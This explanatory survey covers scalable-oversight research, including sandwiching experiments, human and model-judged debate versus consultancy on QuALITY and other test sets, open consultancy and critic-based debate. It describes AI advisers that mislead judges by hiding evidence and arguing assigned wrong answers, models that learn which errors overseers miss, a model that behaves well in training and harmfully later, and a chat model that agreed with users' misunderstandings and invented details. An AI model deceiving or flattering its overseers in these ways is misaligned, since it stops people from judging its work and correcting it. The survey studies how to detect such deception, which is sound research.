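Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, simplified the design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and an answer key took the place of the experts. The questions were multiple choice, with four options each, and came from two test sets:

- **MMLU** consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. Many require specialist knowledge.
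- **QuALITY** asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question.

Five people worked on each test set. They chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be a helpful assistant. A reset button cleared the conversation so that participants could ask again without the model's earlier answer influencing the new one. They then chose an option and stated their confidence. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

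| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person using the model scored about 10 points higher on both tests than the model's best result alone. Combined votes, weighted by confidence, came closer to the experts' scores but did not reach them.

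The table leaves out one participant from each group. Without help, these two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, respectively, well above the model, so they did not count as non-experts. Excluding them fits the design, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help. The remaining results come from four people per test.

Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after each question so they could learn which strategies worked. People supervising a model that knows more than any expert would get no such feedback. The feedback probably made little difference to the scores, since accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

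### Confident mistakes

Participants came to trust the model on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, many asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story to check them. The model sometimes agreed with a participant's misunderstanding, and it invented details when a question required interpretation.

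Access to the model raised people's average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The combined vote was most overconfident at its maximum confidence of 99%, where it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. If someone had trained a model on only the most confident MMLU answers, almost one in five of those answers would have been wrong.

One participant was asked which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment. The correct answer was authoritarian. The participant followed the recommended procedure, first asking the model for background and then testing two of the options as true-or-false statements, with the conversation reset before each. The model answered that democratic leadership had been the most productive, and later that the statement naming authoritarian leadership was false. The participant chose "democratic."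 Cross-examination can expose errors when a model gives conflicting answers, but here the model was wrong in much the same way each time.

### How much came from what people already knew

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 192 people, and the advantage disappeared. Each person answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, and their instructions included the strategies that had seemed to work in 2022. When the researchers asked the model directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

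Recchia and colleagues then gave 106 freelancers more time and access to the web. The freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, again right 75% of the time, and researched each one for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because finding support for any part of an answer made all of it seem more reliable. A separate group of ten did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%, though two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers.

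The 2022 participants may have done better because they gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of the original data suggests this, since people with the model were less likely to get an MMLU question right when the conversation went beyond one exchange.

Accepting the model's answer whenever they didn't know their own could account for most of the participants' gain on MMLU, without anyone catching the model in a mistake. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. With four options, they score about 57%, which is what participants scored alone. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right 57% of the time, they score about 76%, close to the actual 75.4%. The model was probably weaker on the questions that people found hard, which would lower this rough estimate. The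 same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%, so checking quotations against the story probably did help there.

This advantage shrinks as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, people who know 43% of the answers would raise the score by only about two points.

### When models catch up with the experts

Sandwiching needs a task on which the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts, and by 2026 such tasks were hard to find. For their study of safety-related questions, Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 test sets, looking for ones that had reliable answers and on which models scored below 70%. They rejected many because models already had near-perfect scores.

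On the eight test sets that Shi and colleagues kept, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, slightly more often than the majority vote of three unassisted people. People were right and Sonnet wrong on another 12.7% of the questions, so always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But the automatic methods the researchers tried for choosing between the two were, on average, slightly worse than just using the better source. People also struggled to choose among three candidate answers from Sonnet. When its first choice was wrong but another was right, those who picked from the list found the right one only 11% of the time on one test set and 16% on another.

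*Human-AI Complementarity* points out that once a model's judgments are as good as experts', researchers may need new ways of getting reference answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes one for problems that cross several specialties. A specialist who can't say which option is right may still be able to rule one out. If a model is wrong on 30% of four-option questions, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong options at random for each question, the model will choose the ruled-out option 10% of the time. Researchers can multiply that 10% by three to estimate the error rate without knowing any of the correct answers.

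Sandwiching remains practical where the user lacks a skill that other people have. Zhou and colleagues described their website experiments this way, since the user can't write a technical specification and the expert evaluator takes no part in writing it. Researchers can also create a gap artificially, as with the five-minute limit. A person who hasn't read the story needs help however capable the model is, but the gap is in information rather than capability.

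### A helpful model and a misleading one

Plain chat is a reasonable first test of all three proposals because each depends on people reaching sound judgments with a model's help, and chat is about the simplest form of help. If people couldn't benefit from a model trained to be helpful, there would be little point in building debates or chains of assistants. Participants also improvised parts of the proposals, such as splitting a question into smaller ones. Bowman and colleagues argued that the experiment loses little by leaving out training, because a developer could train the model on any answers that people had reliably extracted from it. The same design can test debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling in place of chat.

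One objection to these experiments is that the model made mistakes but was not trying to mislead anyone. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people chose correctly although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer by asking several questions, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. A model that was good at deceiving people would avoid contradicting itself. Cotra also acknowledged being unsure how much such work would help against a model that behaves well in training and causes harm later.

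The chat model in the 2022 experiment was never trained against the participants' verdicts, and this omission matters more than Bowman and colleagues allowed. A model trained to win people's approval may learn which errors they tend to miss, so the results do not show how well people can judge the answers of a model trained that way.

A year later, Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023) presented a research program built on debate. An audience member asked why models should not argue for what they believe, as scientists do in peer review. Bowman replied that researchers should not assume a model will pick the side its evidence best supports, and compared debate to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. Debate also makes sandwiching more demanding, because even a helpful model must argue for a wrong answer if the experimenter assigns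 it one.

Bowman's collaborators also built a harder test set, GPQA, of biology, chemistry and physics questions written by people with PhD-level training. Specialists in other fields did poorly on the questions even after searching the web for half an hour or more. When Bowman spoke, GPT-4 with web search got 39% right.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) changes what such experiments measure. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery objected that earlier debate experiments had scored a method by the judge's accuracy. A judge who always believed the model's answer would score very well on that measure, because today's models usually pick the right answer, but would be exercising no oversight. In a quick check on school math problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer over 90% of the time. The objection applies equally to the 2022 chat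 experiment.

Their second complaint was about consultancy, the usual baseline for debate, in which a single model argues to the judge for one answer. In most experiments that answer is wrong half the time, so when debate beats consultancy, it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is often wrong.

Sudhir and colleagues instead measured how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The model argues for the right answer in one run and a wrong answer in another, and the judge each time gives a probability that the model's answer is correct. If the judge gives the right answer 0.8 and the wrong one 0.6, the advantage of honesty is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. The probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A judge who believes everything gives both answers the same probability, so honesty has no advantage.

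They tried this on 100 school math problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, making the arguments. They used a different scoring formula here, with a maximum of 2:

| Method | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone, with no arguments | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

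Debate did best, but only slightly better than letting the judge answer without help, probably because the judge could already solve most of these problems. The result also depends on the assumption that a model told to defend a wrong answer behaves like one that wants to deceive. Sudhir and colleagues noted that averages can hide rare failures, such as one piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses and that lets a model escape.

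Consultancy is the closest of these methods to the 2022 chat experiment because the judge can question the model. Questioning a helpful model was associated with better answers. But when the model argued for whichever side it was assigned, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, was much worse at telling truth from falsehood than it was with no conversation.

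## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In Sudhir and colleagues' test, the judge could already solve most of the math problems, which left little for a debate to add. Researchers at New York University had earlier made the judge depend on the debaters by asking questions about a long story that only the debaters could read. This creates an information gap like the one in the 2018 digit experiment. Much of the early evidence in favor of debate comes from experiments of this kind.

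### Stories as test material

The stories come from QuALITY, the question set that Bowman and colleagues also used in their chat experiment. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted its questions to require more than skimming. Contributors read a whole passage before writing its questions, and people under tight time limits could answer only about half of the questions.

Debate researchers mostly used QuALITY's science fiction stories, many of them from the 1950s to the 1970s. Because the events are invented, general knowledge is almost no help to a judge. A debater can support a claim with a quotation, and a computer can instantly check that the words appear in the text. A debater can also argue dishonestly for a wrong answer, because QuALITY's readers marked the most tempting one for each question, and a long story usually contains a few lines that seem to support it.

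### One argument each, then one reply

The first attempt gave judges limited access to the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story and choose between the two answers.

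Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts for both answers, and some saw the excerpts and the arguments. Judges with only the story did worst. Those with the story and the excerpts did best, and adding the arguments did not help.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently, so neither argument pointed out what was wrong with the other. They also worried that the time limit made the task artificial, although limits of 60 and 120 seconds had given similar results in a pilot. A quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they distrusted the arguments, but these judges were about as accurate as the rest.

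In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave the existing arguments to new writers, who wrote counterarguments with excerpts of their own. Sixteen judges, selected for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain if unsure. After the second round, judges who saw only excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, while judges who also read the arguments and counterarguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The differences were not statistically significant, and they nearly vanished when the researchers penalized wrong answers more heavily.

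Badly written arguments probably don't explain the result, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. They concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension, though it might still help with other tasks.

### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed several things at once. Their judges never saw the story, apart from the lines that debaters quoted. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of the university's debate team. The judge could also ask questions and decide when to stop:

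1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, and estimates how likely each is to be right.
2. The debaters write opening statements for their assigned answers without seeing each other's. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations that the software marks as genuine.
3. The judge updates the estimates, comments or asks questions, and either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.
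4. In later rounds, the debaters speak one after the other.

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of times the judge continued the debate. A judge who gives the right answer 90% after two extra rounds scores about −0.25, while one who gives it 10% after two extra rounds scores about −3.4. A judge who guesses 50–50 at the start scores −1. Judges therefore benefit from giving honest estimates and lose heavily for confident mistakes.

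Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, the single-adviser format that Sudhir and colleagues later criticized. The consultant had read the story and defended an answer chosen at random. The judge questioned the consultant for as long as seemed useful. Consultants had twice as much space per round as a debater, so both formats allowed the same amount of text. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, in which a model may learn to sound right to a person who cannot check its claims.

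Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. If the formats were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the team started collecting consultancies months after it started collecting debates, and the mix of participants had changed by then. When the researchers adjusted for who was judging, the difference remained statistically significant, but only barely.

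Debate judges scored −0.89 on average, only slightly better than the −1 for an immediate 50–50 guess. Consultancy judges averaged −1.24, which is worse than the score for guessing immediately.

One question that the team used in both formats shows how an opponent can help the judge. In the spy story *The Cool War*, a Russian agent called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. The honest debater later quoted a line in which Pashkov, having taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge gave the right answer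 a 99% probability.

In the consultancy, a consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven rounds. The judge asked what a dishonest person would quote in favor of the other answer. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans were arrested, but never that Pashkov had planted the invoice. The judge suspected that the consultant might be hiding evidence but couldn't find it, and ended up 60% confident in the wrong answer.

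The most common problem in consultancies was that judges failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of the roughly 25 consultancies they got wrong. Judges also got about 25 debates wrong. In 46% of those debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument. Judges also ended a third of them too soon, leaving no time for a reply. Michael and colleagues found these results encouraging because more skilled debaters should miss less evidence, while more skilled consultants should hide it better.

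The same study found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 played the experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

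### Language models as debaters

Three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported a positive result with models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used newer models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, and put more work into making them argue well. Each debate had three rounds, and in each round the debaters wrote their arguments at the same time.

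A program compared every quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labeled exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations.

To make debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues used a method called best-of-N. The debater writes N versions of its next argument, usually 16. A second model, which is not given the story, evaluates each version alongside a stock reply in which the opponent merely claims to be right. It estimates how likely a judge is to side with the debater, and the version with the highest estimate goes into the debate. The method is used for both the honest and dishonest sides, and neither the debaters nor the second model is told which answer is correct.

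The researchers tested GPT-4-Turbo and people as judges. They recruited 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how good their explanations were.

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate from earlier data) |

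Debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between a model judge with no help and one that could read the story. Human judges also knew fairly well when to trust their verdicts. On the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% confident, their accuracy rose to 94%. They tended to be underconfident, unlike the judges in the 2022 chat experiment, who had been far too confident.

One debate is about Teena, a character who hikes with her neighbor Eddie. Debater A has the right answer, that they look for uranium, find nothing and eat lunch. Debater B has to argue that Eddie teaches Teena about isotopes on the hike, and quotes a passage where he explains how scientists make elements radioactive. Debater A replies that this conversation happens at dinner, after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is. Debater B then says that the timing matters less than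 Teena's "ongoing learning experience," a much weaker claim than the assigned answer.

Checking quotations would not have settled this debate. Eddie's explanation is in the story, so a check could confirm its wording but not whether he gave it during the hike. To understand that quotation, the judge needed a second one, which only the opponent had a reason to provide.

Khan and colleagues also compared 20 debaters of varying skill. Persuasiveness helped both sides, but it helped the side with the right answer more, so judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The debate result is the study's most important one for the 2018 proposal, which depends on lies becoming harder to defend as both players improve.

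The evidence is limited, because choosing the best of 16 arguments puts far less pressure on a model than training it to win. GPT-4-Turbo also stopped improving when it chose from 32 arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters to win debates on QuALITY.

### How consultancy affects the comparison

A small calculation shows how much of debate's lead comes from making consultants defend the wrong answer half the time. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right in about 60% of consultancies with a dishonest human consultant. Since their overall accuracy was 74%, they must have been right in about 88% of those with an honest one:

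(88% + 60%) / 2 = 74%

Now suppose that consultants choose their own answers and pick the right one 90% of the time. If the judges behave as before, their accuracy rises to about 85%, slightly above the 84% for debate:

0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 85%

The effect is larger with a gullible judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical judge who believes the consultant that often whether or not the consultant is right.

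| | Human judges | Judge who believes 90% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant right half the time | 74% | 50% |
| Consultant right 90% of the time | 85% | 82% |
| Debate | 84% | 76% |

The debate figures come from the two studies. Debate has an advantage over consultancy here because one of the two debaters always has the right answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) object in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this kind of consultancy can be artificially weak, because a consultant may have to defend an answer it would never have given. In their experiments, the consultant defends its own answer.

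Still, a supervisor with a question beyond their knowledge cannot know whether a model is right 90% of the time or 50%. The random draw makes consultancy a reasonable test of whether a judge can resist deception, and debate has a large lead on that test: judges were 84% accurate with debate and about 60% accurate with a dishonest consultant. But the ten-point difference in overall accuracy is a poor estimate of how much debate would improve feedback to a model that mostly tells the truth.

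### How the game changed from 2018

Hiding the text from the judge follows the 2018 digit game. Debaters can choose which verified quotations to show but cannot falsify them, much as with the pixels in that game. A quotation usually needs more interpretation than a pixel, so these debates are a better test of argument.

The experimenters also assigned the sides, as Irving and colleagues had done with the digits, so the studies show that the right answer is easier to defend but not that a debater would choose it. Khan and colleagues found that models trained to be honest often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A judge can easily get such a debate right, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that debate works. Using the most tempting wrong answer made concessions less common.

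The researchers also cut QuALITY's four options to two, one of them correct, so a judge who guesses is right half the time and a debate is never between two wrong answers. If debaters wrote their own answers to an open question, both might be wrong. Michael said in his talk that researchers had not done enough work on how a judge should choose between two wrong answers in a way that pushes a model in the right direction.

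The experiments also changed the judge's job. In the original theory, a debate narrows to one small point that the judge can check, such as whether 15 is prime. As Michael and colleagues describe the 2018 rules, a debater caught in a lie should automatically lose, which gives good debaters a reason never to lie. They dropped this rule because even their skilled debaters sometimes misread a story, and a judge could not always tell whether someone had lied. Their judges weighed the whole debate instead, as did Khan and colleagues' judges.

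Longer debates did not help Khan and colleagues' model judges either. The judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker ones got worse as the debate continued. In the 2018 theory, by contrast, each further statement lets the same judge settle harder problems. The lack of improvement may be due more to the questions than to debate itself, since the right quotation can often settle a dispute about a story without a long chain of replies.

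These experiments are inference-only, but Khan and colleagues kept one important condition of the original proposal when they chose arguments by how convincing they seemed rather than by an answer key.

### Finding evidence or checking arguments

A judge who knows nothing about a story benefits from almost any relevant quotation, so the debaters may have helped mainly by searching the text rather than by helping the judge check an argument. Elasky and colleagues raise this objection and note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage.

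Two earlier results suggest that debate did not work mainly by exposing bad reasoning. In Parrish and colleagues' first study, excerpts helped judges but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues later tried debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately with quotations alone and least accurately with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations reduced its accuracy because they made the dishonest side more persuasive.

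The objection may also explain why Michael and colleagues succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had failed. Michael and colleagues pointed to longer debates, questions from the judge and a fully hidden text as reasons. But Khan and colleagues found that human judges did no better when they could question the debaters, and that model judges did no better with extra rounds. The hidden text is therefore the most likely cause, perhaps together with more skillful debaters.

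Michael and colleagues answered this kind of objection by arguing that hiding the story imitates a debate between systems that know much more than the judge, since a language model has read far more than any person could. For example, someone evaluating a transit plan cannot read every engineering report and passenger survey behind it. Two debaters who each searched those documents for passages that undermine the other's case would do much of the supervisor's work.

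Competition between debaters also seems to matter, not just the amount of text they reveal. Judges did better with debates even though debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story and consultants revealed 5.8%. As with Pashkov's invoice, an opponent supplies the lines that a dishonest consultant leaves out.

This defense works best for knowledge that a debater can quote. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that a dishonest debater could invent a different story without verified quotations, and that a model may know things for which it cannot cite a source. Michael and colleagues raised a similar concern about intuition built from many examples. An engineer who has seen hundreds of similar projects may sense that a tunnel will go over budget, but no single page would prove it to a judge.

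Hiding the story from the judge also does not reproduce the gap in capability that debate is ultimately meant to bridge. Carro, Mester and colleagues write in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that when the judge has the same information as the debaters, debate has not consistently beaten a judge who answers without one.

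## Debates in which nothing is hidden from the judge

Debate was designed for judges who are less capable than the debaters. To study that gap, researchers have to show the judge everything the debaters see and make the judge weaker in some other way. Since 2024 they have mostly used a less capable language model as the judge.

Some experiments replace the human judge with a model and also remove the hidden text, so either change could be the reason when debate stops helping. Replacing the judge makes a difference even when there is a hidden text. In the story debates run by Khan and colleagues, human judges did better than model judges in every format.

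### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of gap directly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They turned nine existing test sets into two-option questions, sampled 128 questions from each, and made about five million calls to language models.

| What the judge sees | Test sets |
|---|---|
| The question, but not the article that answers it | QuALITY (long stories), BoolQ (short articles), GPQA with an explanatory article |
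| Everything the debaters see | MMLU (exam questions), GPQA (graduate-level science), GSM8KQA (mathematics and coding), PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles), TruthfulQA (questions designed to test truthfulness) |
| Everything, including images | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round a debater wrote four drafts and submitted the most persuasive. The consultant defended the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another.

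Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task. Direct answering, in which the judge gets no help, is a harder comparison, because debate adds nothing if the judge does just as well alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
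| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma was too weak to benefit much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap. Only the other two judges in the last column are informative, and one showed a small gain while the other showed no significant difference. On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate again made no significant difference. Even on the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article.

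Some of the smaller results are also discouraging for the 2018 theory. One round of debate worked as well as three. Choosing the best of four drafts made debaters more persuasive but did not make judges significantly more accurate. Stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts, as they had for Khan and colleagues, but the effect was weaker and appeared mainly when the judge couldn't see the article. More encouragingly, the right answer was easier for every debater to defend than the wrong one.

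Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate, partly because the judges had been trained far more to answer questions than to weigh two opposing arguments. Asking the judges to reason step by step made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because they then relied on their own weak reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments. Training in judging might fix this. The debaters' training in honesty may also have made them poor advocates for wrong answers.

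### Letting the model choose its answer

Kenton and colleagues also acknowledged that ordinary consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. A few months earlier, Fabien Roger had proposed a harder one in *Open consultancy* (2024). The model chooses which answer to defend, and training rewards it for convincing the judge. After training, the user accepts the answer the model chooses.

A made-up case shows why letting the consultant choose its side could work much better than ordinary consultancy. A judge hears one argument at a time and believes the best argument for the right answer 70% of the time, and the best argument for the wrong answer 60% of the time. In ordinary consultancy, the judge reaches the right verdict in 70% of the runs where the consultant defends the right answer and 40% of the runs where it defends the wrong one, or 55% overall if the two are equally common. A model that can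 choose its side, and is trained until it convinces this judge as often as possible, will always defend the right answer, even though the judge does barely better than chance in ordinary consultancy.

Roger saw another advantage of open consultancy on problems that need a long calculation. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation, because half the time the result will support the opponent. An open consultant can do the calculation first, then decide what to defend. Open consultancy also closely resembles ordinary training from human feedback, where the model also picks its own answer. If debate can't beat open consultancy, the extra trouble is hard to justify. Roger put a 70% probability on open consultancy beating both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY if researchers trained the consultant by reinforcement learning.

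If the judge instead believed the wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 60%, the model would learn to defend the wrong answer every time. The judge would then be correct 30% of the time, compared with 45% in ordinary consultancy. Akbir Khan, who had led the study of persuasive debaters, objected that the truth is not guaranteed an advantage when the judge hears only one side. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is irrational, but might just as easily accept one that it is rational. In a debate, the judge would see both arguments and could believe only one of them.

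Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate by sorting their existing transcripts. They counted a consultancy as open if the consultant had defended the answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro gives when asked directly. In open debate, they treated the debater defending that answer as the one who had chosen which answer to defend, and the other as the opponent. Gemini's direct answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images.

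Judges tended to believe an open consultant whether it was right or wrong. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate were a little less accurate when the model had chosen the right answer but much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one. Overall accuracy was no higher with debate, and it was lower on the hidden-text tasks.

A less accurate judge can still give a model better rewards. If a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly, a judge who always believes the consultant is right 84 times but rewards all 16 wrong answers. If the judge in a debate sides with the model on 80% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, the judge is right only about 75 times but rewards about 67 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The share of rewarded answers that are wrong therefore falls from 16% to about 11%. A judge who believes everything also gives every answer the same reward,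 so the model can't learn anything from the rewards.

Sorting old transcripts does not test Roger's idea, because no model chose a side in order to win. In a forum discussion of the DeepMind paper, Roger described open consultancy as "a way of extracting the beliefs of a model," which is different from catching the model's mistakes. It is still unknown whether a model trained to be convincing would keep defending what it believes.

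### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their baseline in May 2026 and gave the debaters more freedom. As in the 2018 game, neither debater is assigned a side. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. Another copy, the critic, chooses whether to agree with it and explains why. The weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and rules the solution right or wrong. The baseline leaves out the critic.

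The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver works out a rule from a few examples of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. A computer could check every solution, so the researchers knew which verdicts were correct.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%. The researchers also read samples of the transcripts, and all of them for two pairings, to see how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution itself.

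| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
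| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. In all three pairings, judges with a critic approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as they did without one. That is the more useful kind of improvement for training, since approving a wrong solution trains the model to produce more like it.

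Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was clearly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. In the two pairings that gained nothing, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain from listening. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage can't explain why debate helped in only some of them.

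The judge also had to check what the critic said. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes a success and a failure. In the successful case, the programming problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number, s. The proposer's program declared the task impossible only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge checked that the program worked on the sample inputs and approved it. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. With three nodes, the subtrees then have sizes 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. A sum of 3 is therefore impossible, but the program would accept it. The judge worked through this example and rejected the program.

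In the failed case, a program gave the right output for every input except 0, and an honest critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that listed a special rule for 0 that the program did not contain. The judge then confidently dismissed the objection and reached the wrong verdict, even though no opponent had misled it.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. When the researchers showed the judges in the three successful pairings only the solution and the critic's first statement, 94% to 99% of their verdicts stayed the same. The judge's task is therefore much like using one of OpenAI's critic models. Kenton and colleagues and Khan and colleagues also found no benefit from extra rounds. Elasky and colleagues don't treat these results as evidence against longer debates in training, because later rounds might matter more if training taught debaters how to use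 them.

The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The three pairings that gained were also the most capable, and they included the only two that worked on puzzles, so general ability or the type of task could explain part of the difference. In every pairing, the two conditions were also either both met or both unmet, so the experiment can't show what happens when a good critic is paired with a judge who won't check, or a poor critic with a judge who will.

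The method may also depend on tasks where a flaw in the argument means a wrong answer. In pilot debates on math problems, models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, so a critic could find a real error in the reasoning without helping the judge decide whether the answer was right.

### Human judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues saw people's prior beliefs as a risk in 2018, but these experiments include nothing comparable to such beliefs. Two later studies recruited people partly for their beliefs.

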